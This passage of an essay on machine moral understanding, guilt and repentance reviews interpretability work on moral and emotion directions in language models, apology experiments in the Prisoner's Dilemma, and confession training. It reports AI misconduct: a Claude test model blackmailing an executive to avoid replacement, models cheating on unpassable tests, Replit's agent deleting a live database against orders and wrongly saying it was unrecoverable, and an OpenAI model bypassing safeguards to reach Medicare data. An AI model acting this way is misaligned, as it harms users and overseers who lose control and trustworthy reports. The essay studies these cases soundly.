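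Their opponents can reply that some models missed relevant facts when nobody had highlighted them, and that verdicts changed with the wording, the layout and the user's job. They can add that recognising considerations in a list would be the easiest part of the task for a facsimile. A single score cannot settle the dispute. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the research group to which Lazar has belonged, observes that researchers define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about models.

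These failures bear mainly on whether present models meet the standard of skilled use, and they suggest that the tested models met it unevenly. They matter less to the case made by opponents who require feeling or a shared life. Sparrow, for example, would deny that a machine could repent even if its verdicts were always consistent, so he cannot give inconsistent verdicts as his reason, and better scores would not refute him.

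A more serious gap is that none of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey checked whether models' verdicts actually rested on their stated reasons, although 33 asked models to justify their verdicts. The story about the tea shows why this matters. After the narrator said that he had done nothing wrong, Claude blamed him for "overstepping boundaries" and being "paternalistic". Those are good reasons to blame him, but he had treated his girlfriend in exactly the same way in the version where Claude blamed nobody.

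## What the models represent when they process moral words

Claude called the boyfriend in the story about the tea "paternalistic", but we can't tell from its explanation what produced the verdict. Researchers can look for the cause in a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. Anyone with full access to the model can record these numbers while it reads or writes. In 2026, researchers used such recordings to look for moral concepts and emotions such as guilt.

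### Reading a concept, using it and understanding it

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers. Suppose researchers want to know whether these lists distinguish cruelty from other things. They collect pairs of similar sentences, such as one about a man kicking a dog and one about a man walking a dog. They run the sentences through the model, record the numbers *h* at one layer, and train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds apart. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

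score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The probe classifies a sentence as cruelty if its score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probe sorts the sentences correctly, but leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then try the probe on new sentences. If it still sorts them correctly, they can read the concept, or something that regularly accompanies it, from the model's activity. The weights also define a direction, which is a way of changing the numbers in that activity that raises the score.

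It doesn't follow that the model uses what the probe reads. A forester can read an old drought from a tree's rings, but the tree does nothing with that record. To test for use, researchers steer the model. They add a direction *v* to its numbers while it is working, and see whether its output changes:

new *h* = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. If strengthening the concept of cruelty makes the model judge an ambiguous story more harshly, and weakening it makes the judgment milder, the direction affects the model's verdicts. But a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model, so researchers also need to test random directions for comparison. Weakening a concept is often more informative than strengthening it, because it can show what the model normally relies on.

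A system can also use information without understanding it. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The thermostat uses the information about temperature that the strip carries, but nobody thinks it understands cold. Philosophers who equate understanding with skilled use can say that understanding cold would require far more uses of this information, and connections with other concepts. Those who think understanding requires feeling or a shared life say that no number of uses or connections would be enough.

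### Moral concerns in fourteen models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several partly separate concerns. It looks for five of these (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven of the models had been trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

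For each concern, Yu and colleagues ran about 200 short scenarios through a model, averaged its internal activity, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction. They also used scenarios about breaches of convention as a control, so the comparison resembles Turiel's test with hitting and pyjamas.

They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven text-prediction models, each of the five directions separated the relevant posts from the conventional baseline better than chance. The models had therefore learned these distinctions before anyone rewarded them for giving approved answers. Further training had mixed effects: for example, it made care stand out more in the smaller Llama model but made all five concerns stand out less in the smallest Qwen model. The separations were modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard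 deviations even at the layer where each was greatest, so the two groups of posts overlapped a good deal.

Yu and colleagues then steered the models while the models answered a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure the same concerns in people. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers rose steadily when the researchers strengthened the concern and fell when they weakened it. Steering also changed answers about general values and political ideology, in ways that fit the known link in people between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

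Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are more than stochastic parrots, and they are right that the models have organised moral information that affects what they write. But a model's answers to a questionnaire don't show how it would act. A model that agrees more strongly that loyalty matters might not keep a secret, and a person who had studied how loyal people talk could give the same answers without being loyal.

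### What the moral directions have in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how such directions relate to one another in three fairly small models from Ai2, an American AI laboratory. None of the models had been trained to be a chatbot. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six concerns (the same five plus liberty), using 40 pairs of moral and neutral sentences for each.

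The probes were nearly perfect on new sentences, but there were only 16 for each concern, and even a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. Better evidence comes from earlier stages of one model's training. The probes did no better than chance before training began and were right 97 per cent of the time after 5,000 training steps, so they were detecting something the model had learned.

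Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for the six moral concerns using the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model represented only that a sentence was about morality, and close to 0 if it represented the concerns as unrelated topics. The average was 0.26 for the moral concerns, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic, grammaticality and positive or negative sentiment. The model thus seemed to distinguish the moral concerns while also representing something they had in common.

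That common element may not be morality. Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment does not rule out a general sensitivity to emotion. The comparison was also easy, because nobody would expect tense and topic to have much in common. A comparison with six kinds of misfortune, such as illness, drought and shipwreck, would be a harder test. If they shared the same element, the model might be representing harm instead of wrongdoing.

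Reblitz-Richardson also examined 300 dilemmas that each set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. Probes could usually distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences. On average, the two concerns in a dilemma accounted for about 12 per cent of its direction, compared with about 4 per cent for concerns not involved in it. The two also contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the conflict itself rather than an answer it has already reached.

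This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The probes were trained to recognise dilemmas, not which side the model favoured, so they could easily have missed a verdict. Each probe was also trained on 16 dilemmas together, so the two sides would balance even if the model favoured care in half of them and authority in the rest. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the remaining 88 per cent partly to features of moral conflict, but suggests that it may also reflect the difference in style between brief stories and plain statements.

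Reblitz-Richardson made some preliminary attempts at steering but did not compare the results with steering along random directions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that moral distinctions can be read from these models than that the models use them.

### Guilt in Claude

Neither study looked at guilt. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, part of a larger study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by its developer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each, conveying the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym. In one story about guilt, a man has pawned the ring his grandmother gave him for his proposal. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions.

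The resulting direction for guilt made words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely, and the direction for sadness did the same for "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The directions also responded to what a message implied. In two otherwise identical messages, a user said that they had taken Tylenol and felt great, and the direction for terror was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

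Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened a model's representation of guilt and had the model complete the sentence "He feels". The model described a man who was ashamed, called himself "a horrible person" and said he could not be forgiven. It evidently connects guilt with forgiveness, though guilty people can usually be forgiven. Strengthening this representation also made words for guilt more likely after "I feel", but in the sample reply the researchers print, the model wrote that it feels attentive and ready to help, and is unsure how deep its feelings go.

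Sorting the 171 emotions into ten groups by similarity put "guilty" with "ashamed", "remorseful", "regretful" and "sorry", and put "sympathetic" in a different group with "compassionate" and "kind". Copilot's "sorry" could have meant either sympathy or an admission of fault. Researchers with access to the model could investigate which it was by checking whether the "sympathetic" or the "guilty" direction was more active when it produced the word.

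In one test message, much like the one to Copilot, a user opened a conversation by complaining that the model's last response had been completely unhelpful. The model replied that it appreciated the directness and that the user was right to point this out. Just before it replied, the direction for "loving" became more active, as it did for all eight messages in this test, including one about ancient honey. In other experiments, strengthening this direction made the model more inclined to agree with users when it should not. A chatbot might therefore accept blame out of something more like warmth than guilt, but one reply is not enough to establish that.

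### Desperation and blackmail

Desperation had the clearest effects on behaviour. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. When Sofroniew and colleagues slightly strengthened the model's representation of desperation, the figure rose to 72 per cent, and when they weakened it by the same amount, the figure fell to zero. The fall to zero suggests that desperation contributed to the blackmail even without any strengthening.

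Weakening the model's nervousness also led to more blackmail. The model then showed few moral reservations, though it could still use moral words fluently. In one trial, it used them to argue that its threat was ethically justified.

In another experiment, the model had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. Strengthening its representation of desperation raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent of attempts at the lowest setting to about 70 per cent at the highest. Yet in one example where the researchers did this, the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. A chatbot's tone is therefore an unreliable guide to the internal states that affect its conduct, so a remorseful reply need not come from anything like remorse.

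These figures concern desperation, and we cannot assume that guilt would have similar effects. In people, guilt may lead to confession or concealment. It would be useful to know whether a model with a stronger representation of guilt reports its own mistakes more often or just apologises more.

### Why representing guilt is not feeling guilty

When the direction for guilt is active in Claude, the model may only be processing a description of someone else's guilt, much as a judge reading a murderer's confession thinks about his guilt without feeling guilty herself. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion representations were used for the user, the chatbot and characters in stories. The model distinguished the emotions of whoever was speaking from those of the other party, but the researchers found no representations reserved for the chatbot.

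Guilt is also normally about something one has done. When the researchers strengthened guilt and asked the model what had just happened, it replied that it had no information about what had happened and no memory of earlier conversations. It did not confess to anything. A person who woke up feeling very guilty would probably wonder what she had done.

Guilt usually lasts, but the representations mostly tracked whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, and the researchers' attempt to find a more lasting emotional state gave no convincing result. Deep remorse for the length of a phrase sounds as odd as Wittgenstein's example of someone feeling deep grief for a second. Sofroniew and colleagues answer that a model can look back at earlier text and call up the same emotion whenever it is needed, so a continuous state may be the wrong thing to look for. That answer is reasonable for a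 single conversation but less convincing for remorse, which can trouble a person for years.

None of this proves that Claude feels nothing. A person's guilt presumably depends on representations in her brain, so finding similar ones in a machine is not evidence against feeling. But the experiments measured only what the representations respond to and what they cause. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their work did not address subjective experience.

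Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the results matter even if the model is only playing a character, because a chatbot does its work by playing a character, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what the chatbot does. Unlike a threat made on stage, a threat that a chatbot sent in character from a real email account would reach a real victim.

### What remains of "mere words"

The experiments on desperation are strong evidence that models can have representations of emotion that affect their behaviour. This counts against the general claim that nothing behind a model's emotional language affects what it does, which may be what people mean when they call a chatbot's apology mere words. It does not refute that claim for apologies, because a chatbot could have such representations and still say "sorry" out of habit.

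Others mean that nobody intends anything by the words. This claim still largely holds, because a representation of guilt is not the kind of communicative intention Grice described. Searle could also add such a representation to his Chinese Room by having the rulebook tell the man to keep a tally, raise it whenever certain characters appear, and choose his answers partly by its size. The tally might track guilt very well and change his answers, but he would still not know that it had anything to do with guilt. A direction that responds to a dangerous dose, and not just to the word "dangerous", is harder to reconcile with the stochastic parrot that Bender and her co-authors describe.

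The view that words keep their public meaning regardless of who produces them does not depend on these results. They matter more to Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. Its first condition, that internal states carry information about the world, now looks easier to meet. Its second, that the states have the function of carrying that information, is harder to meet because the moral directions already exist in models that have only learned to predict text. In those models, the directions may function only to help predict what people will write about cruelty or loyalty.

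The results most support the view that understanding is skilled use, because steering offers a direct way to study what Piantadosi and Hill call conceptual role. But similarity between directions is weak evidence of which inferences a model makes. The group that contains "guilty" also contains "grief-stricken" and "nostalgic", which can describe a widow who has done nothing wrong. To show that a model grasps guilt, researchers would need to find that representing someone as guilty leads it to represent that person as having done wrong, and that evidence of a good excuse reverses this.

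Those who think moral understanding requires feeling can accept every figure and still point out that nobody has measured a feeling. Those who think it requires only functional concern have some evidence on their side. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, it ranked helping to defraud elderly people of their savings near the bottom of a list of 64. But when they strongly amplified the model's representation of bliss, it described the same fraud as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". People can also say appalling things cheerfully when drunk, so this does not prove that the model's ordinary aversion is unreal, but it does show that the aversion depends partly on a state unrelated to the victims.

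Sparrow and Wittgenstein's followers think researchers are wrong to look for moral understanding inside a model. If repentance is a pattern in someone's life with other people, no recording of a model's activity during one conversation could reveal it. However, a pattern of conduct must have causes, and a representation of guilt could plausibly be one of them if it regularly led a machine to make amends.

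### How one might look for forgiveness

None of these three studies tests directly for forgiveness or repentance. The 171 emotion words include "remorseful", "sorry" and "resentful", but no word for forgiving or repenting. Forgiveness would be harder to find than guilt because it is not just an emotion. Reduced activity along the resentment direction would not be enough to show forgiveness, since people also stop resenting an injury when they learn that it was nobody's fault.

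Researchers could instead write pairs of stories about people like Lena, who shoved Omar on a railway platform. In one story, Omar learns that the wrong tablets had made her delirious, and he stops resenting her because he no longer thinks she was to blame. In the other, he still thinks she was to blame, but she apologises and he gives up his resentment. Neither story would contain the word "forgive". If a probe trained on some of these pairs could tell which stories in new pairs involved forgiving, the difference between excusing and forgiving could be read from the model's activations.

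The researchers could then strengthen the direction for forgiveness and ask the model whether Lena had been to blame. The answer should still be yes, because Omar can forgive her only if she was. If the answer changes to no, the probe probably found the model's representation of excusing rather than forgiving.

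## Whether an apology changes what the system does next

Researchers can also look for repentance in what a system does after it has apologised. Maimonides gives an old test of this kind in his code of Jewish law, translated online in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Repentance.2.7*. A person's repentance is complete when he has the chance to commit the same sin again and is able to, but refrains because he has repented and not out of fear or weakness. In Maimonides' example, a man who has had unlawful relations with a woman is later alone with her in the same country, as much in love and as strong as before, and holds back.

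Maimonides does not think that everyone who repents gets this chance. He says that someone who repents only in old age, when he can no longer do what he used to do, is still a penitent, though of a lower kind, and that God forgives even a man who repents on the day he dies. He also asks the penitent to regret what he did and resolve never to repeat it. If the penitent has injured another person, he must repay what he owes and ask for forgiveness.

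This test is easier to give to a machine in one respect, because researchers can give a model the same text a thousand times, whereas the man and the woman never meet twice in exactly the same circumstances. Researchers need to repeat the test because refraining once shows very little. The early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of trials. Even if nothing about it had changed, it would refrain in a single new trial 78 per cent of the time, and in ten new trials in a row about 8 per cent of the time (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08).

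The other conditions are harder to meet. If the company took away the model's access to email, the model would stop sending threats only because it no longer could, like the old man who no longer commits his old sins. A model that behaved well only when somebody seemed to be watching would resemble a person who refrains out of fear. Researchers could detect this by removing the signs that the model was being watched.

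A model could pass these checks without having repented. A repaired pocket calculator gives the right answer to a sum it used to get wrong, but nobody thinks it has repented. Passing would show that the fault was gone, which is what most users want. To count as repentance, the improvement would also have to happen because the system recognised that it had done wrong.

### Apology, compensation and the next move

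Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, examined whether models that apologise go on to cooperate. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets none and the other gets 10. A player therefore gets fewer penalty points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

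The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, and each played against a copy of itself. The researchers made up the previous round, telling a model, for example, that it had defected while its opponent cooperated. Each player then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, politeness and repairing trust. Both players saw these choices before making their next move. The researchers varied the penalties, and in most trials they also described one earlier round. They recorded 8,640 games, including 480 that allowed compensation.

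GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time the researchers told them they had defected, and rarely when told they had cooperated. Mistral apologised nearly every time its opponent had taken advantage of it, although it had nothing to apologise for. Claude's apologies depended heavily on who had apologised in the earlier round. When only Claude had defected, it apologised in about 70 per cent of trials if both players had apologised before, but in 23 per cent if only Claude had. People also get tired of always apologising first, but Claude was the only one at fault in both cases.

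The table shows how often a model cooperated after apologising. Where the researchers report a comparison, the figures in brackets are for trials in which it did not apologise.

| Model | After only it had defected | After both had defected | After only its opponent had defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% (41%) | 79% (51%) | 48% (68%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | Rarely apologised |
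| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | Rarely apologised |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% (94%) | 20% |

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign of cooperation if Claude had defected, but a bad sign if it had not. After both players had defected, Mistral was much more likely to cooperate if it had not apologised. The models' stated reasons predicted cooperation no better. When the model that had defected said it wanted to repair trust, both players then cooperated in about 74 per cent of Claude's trials but only 23 per cent of Mistral's.

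In the second experiment, a model that apologised could also take over some of its opponent's penalty points. No model did this when it had cooperated. When only the model had defected, Mistral took points in all 30 trials, GPT-5.5 in 29, Claude in 14 and Gemini in 8. After taking points, GPT-5.5 and Gemini always cooperated, and so did their opponents. Claude cooperated after only 5 of the 14 times it took points, and Mistral after 18 of 30. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite research in which people judged an apology more sincere if the speaker lost something by making it. Claude's and Mistral's apologies could easily have misled people who judged them this way.

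Because each model played against a copy of itself, we can also see how it behaved as the injured party. In the first experiment, Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for its own defection, but the copy it had taken advantage of cooperated only 46 per cent of the time. In the second, the injured copy cooperated after all 8 payments but after only 4 of the 22 apologies made without payment. Many people would also want compensation before trusting the offender again. But we can't conclude that Gemini forgave anyone, since it may have been avoiding another loss.

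Some of the apparent broken promises may have come from Claude misdescribing the options. Option A meant defecting and Option B meant cooperating, but Claude sometimes suggested that both players cooperate by choosing Option A. When it then chose Option A, it did what it had said it would do, so its fault was describing the game wrongly rather than apologising without meaning to change.

The experiment also cannot show that apologising changed what a model did next. The models chose whether to apologise, so whatever led a model to apologise may also have led it to cooperate. Ufeoshi and colleagues acknowledge this. Researchers could test for an effect by deleting the apology from a random half of the trials before the next move and checking whether the moves differ between the two halves.

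It matters even more for repentance that none of the models had really defected in the previous round. The researchers only told them that they had. GPT-5.5 might well have cooperated if it had played that round, in which case its later cooperation would have been its usual behaviour and not a change. That would not pass Maimonides' test, which requires a person to have done the wrong before and then refrain from repeating it.

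### The deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an American software investor who was using it to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent then apologised. In messages that Lemkin published, it wrote that it had panicked and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

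Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced that the company would keep live databases separate from development databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

The agent's message met some of the requirements of a serious apology, since it admitted the fault and did not make light of it. But its claim about panic is as hard to verify as Gemini's remark about its subconscious bias, and its advice about the data was wrong. Smith also counts a promise of reform among the features of a categorical apology, and the agent could not have kept one. Replit's engineers made the changes, which would have protected customers just as well if the agent had written nothing.

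In Maimonides' terms, an agent that cannot reach a live database refrains from deleting it because it lacks the strength. To find out whether the agent itself had changed, someone would have to give it access to what looked like a live database, repeat Lemkin's instruction, and see what it did.

### Who would be repenting

It is not obvious what "the agent itself" refers to. If anything could repent of deleting Lemkin's database, it might be the conversation in which the deletion happened, the character the model presents to users, the model's parameters, or the company.

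The deletion is most plausibly attributed to the conversation, because the record of it was part of the text the model was working from. Other customers may have been using the same model at that moment, in conversations where it deleted nothing. While the conversation lasted, the agent could have admitted the deletion, helped restore the data and asked permission before its next command. But the next conversation normally begins without that text, unless the software has saved some of it, so any repentance would normally end with the conversation.

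Developers also train a model to present a fairly stable character, such as Claude, in all its conversations. When we ask whether a person has reformed, we are usually asking about her character. A model's character can likewise become more careful, but it can do so without any record of what it did wrong. The company can also replace the model and keep the name. Maimonides says that a penitent may change his name, as if to say that he is no longer the man who sinned. The new model, by contrast, has the old name but did not do what the old model did.

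The model's parameters last from one conversation to the next, and any lasting reform would have to involve them. An apology normally leaves them unchanged. But the same parameters can produce a careful accountant or a fictional villain, depending on the instructions, and they do nothing until somebody runs the model. Saying that they repented would be as odd as saying that a thief's brain repented but the thief did not.

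A company can remember what happened, repay a customer and face the same situation again, but it can repent only of what it did itself. If a dog bites a child, the owner can repent of leaving the gate open, but not of biting. Similarly, Replit could repent of letting an agent reach live data without enough protection.

Of the four candidates, only the company can do most of what Maimonides asks with present systems, if a company can repent at all. The character would be a better candidate if it had a lasting memory. Priya's imagined tutor, which admitted betraying her confidence and then kept her secrets for years, had both a character and a lasting memory.

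### OpenAI's apology to Australia

In October 2026, OpenAI apologised publicly for its models' actions. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. The company said the model had been looking for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed any personal health records. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model had bypassed safeguards.

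In his opening statement to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to". He said that this should not have happened, and that "we also should have handled our response better" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

Kwon separates the models' fault in accessing the websites from the company's fault in responding badly. That seems partly fair, since nobody appears to have ordered the intrusion, whereas people were responsible for the delay in reporting it. But people also decided how to test the model and how closely to watch it, and Kwon does not say what they did wrong. Replit's agent blamed itself for a deletion that its makers could have prevented, and Kwon similarly says more about what the models did than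 about how the company let it happen.

According to Pearlman, Kwon also said in his evidence that OpenAI would notify anyone affected by a breach immediately, review its agents' testing back to November 2025, and monitor new models more closely during training. He added that the company had learned it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. On Helmreich's account of apology, these commitments matter more than whether Kwon felt remorse, because Australians can hold the company to them.

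It also gives them a version of Maimonides' test. If another OpenAI model breaks into a government website, the company will again be able to keep quiet for weeks, and people can see whether it does. Even if it reports the breach at once, they may wonder whether it has reformed or is afraid of another hearing. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A legal requirement would protect the public better than a promise, but it would make it harder to tell whether the company had reformed or was just obeying the law.

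### Retraining and a change of heart

Developers can also retrain a model after it has done damage, to make it less likely to do the same thing again. People, too, sometimes stop doing wrong for reasons that have little to do with repentance. A man who takes a drug that makes alcohol sickening may give up drinking without regretting anything he did when drunk. But in the change of heart Hieronymi describes, the offender comes to see that he had no right to treat his victim as he did, and this new judgement changes how he acts.

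People also improve when others correct them, so the contrast isn't absolute. A boy whose parents make him return a stolen toy may at first care only about avoiding punishment, but later understand why the theft mattered to the owner. If retraining taught a model only to avoid one command, it would have done roughly what the drug does for the drinker. If the model then also refused to overwrite somebody's only backup because of what the owner would lose, it would be more like the boy. But the boy can also look back on the theft as something he did, and a model with no such view of its past hasn't repented, even if it behaves better.

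Anthropic has asked religious thinkers how it should shape Claude's character. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* describes a two-day meeting with about 15 Christian leaders in late March 2026. They discussed how Claude should respond to grieving users and whether an AI could be a "child of God". The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report by Elizabeth Dias, describes a longer series of private talks with scholars of several faiths. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, began these talks in 2025. Their purposes included learning how to apply old moral traditions to AI models and raising the possibility that models are conscious. Dias interviewed Olah and 20 of the participants, but many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements,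 so the public record is incomplete.

Cosmos Institute describes Anthropic's work on Claude as an attempt at formation, which ordinarily means shaping a person's character through repeated practice. Training resembles this because it also works by repetition. But a novice in a monastery usually chooses to practise patience and can recognise her own lapses and try again, whereas a model's developers choose what it practises and decide which of its answers are lapses.

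The participants disagreed about what they were helping to form. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches the ethics of AI, told The Indian Express that he had given Anthropic a 35-page critique of its principles for Claude. He argued that morality is more than a list of rules and Claude would have to exercise moral judgement. Charles Camosy, a Catholic bioethicist, took the question of moral status seriously but concluded that current models have no significant moral status. Olah told Dias that he did not know whether models were conscious.

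Critics in Dias's report share Véliz's worry about responsibility. They object that treating models as independent beings conveniently relieves the companies that build them of guilt. For instance, a company might point to a repentant chatbot and say the matter is closed.

### Training models to confess

Repentance usually begins with admitting the fault. Maimonides, in *The Laws of Repentance*, requires the penitent to confess aloud. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a version of GPT-5 to make what they call confessions. After the model had answered a request, they asked it to report whether it had followed its instructions, in letter and in spirit. They rewarded the report only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the one for the original answer, so the model could admit to cheating without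 losing any reward it had gained by it.

They tested the model in situations that can lead models to invent facts, ignore instructions, scheme or cheat at a task. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That would be about 9 per cent of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, but 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth. The model often confessed honestly even before this training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

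Maimonides would not have thought much of these confessions. He compares someone who confesses without resolving to give up the sin to a man who enters a ritual bath holding a dead lizard and cannot become clean until he throws it away. OpenAI's method deliberately separates confession from resolve. If the developers penalised the model for every fault it admitted, it might learn to hide its faults instead of correcting them. They accept confessions that don't change the model's behaviour by themselves because they may learn from them what to correct.

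Confessions of this kind could still be more useful than the apologies chatbots usually make, which tend to follow a complaint. A trained confession is supposed to report a mistake even if nobody has noticed it. Lemkin needed to know exactly what the agent had deleted, and that he could get it back, far more than he needed an account of its panic.
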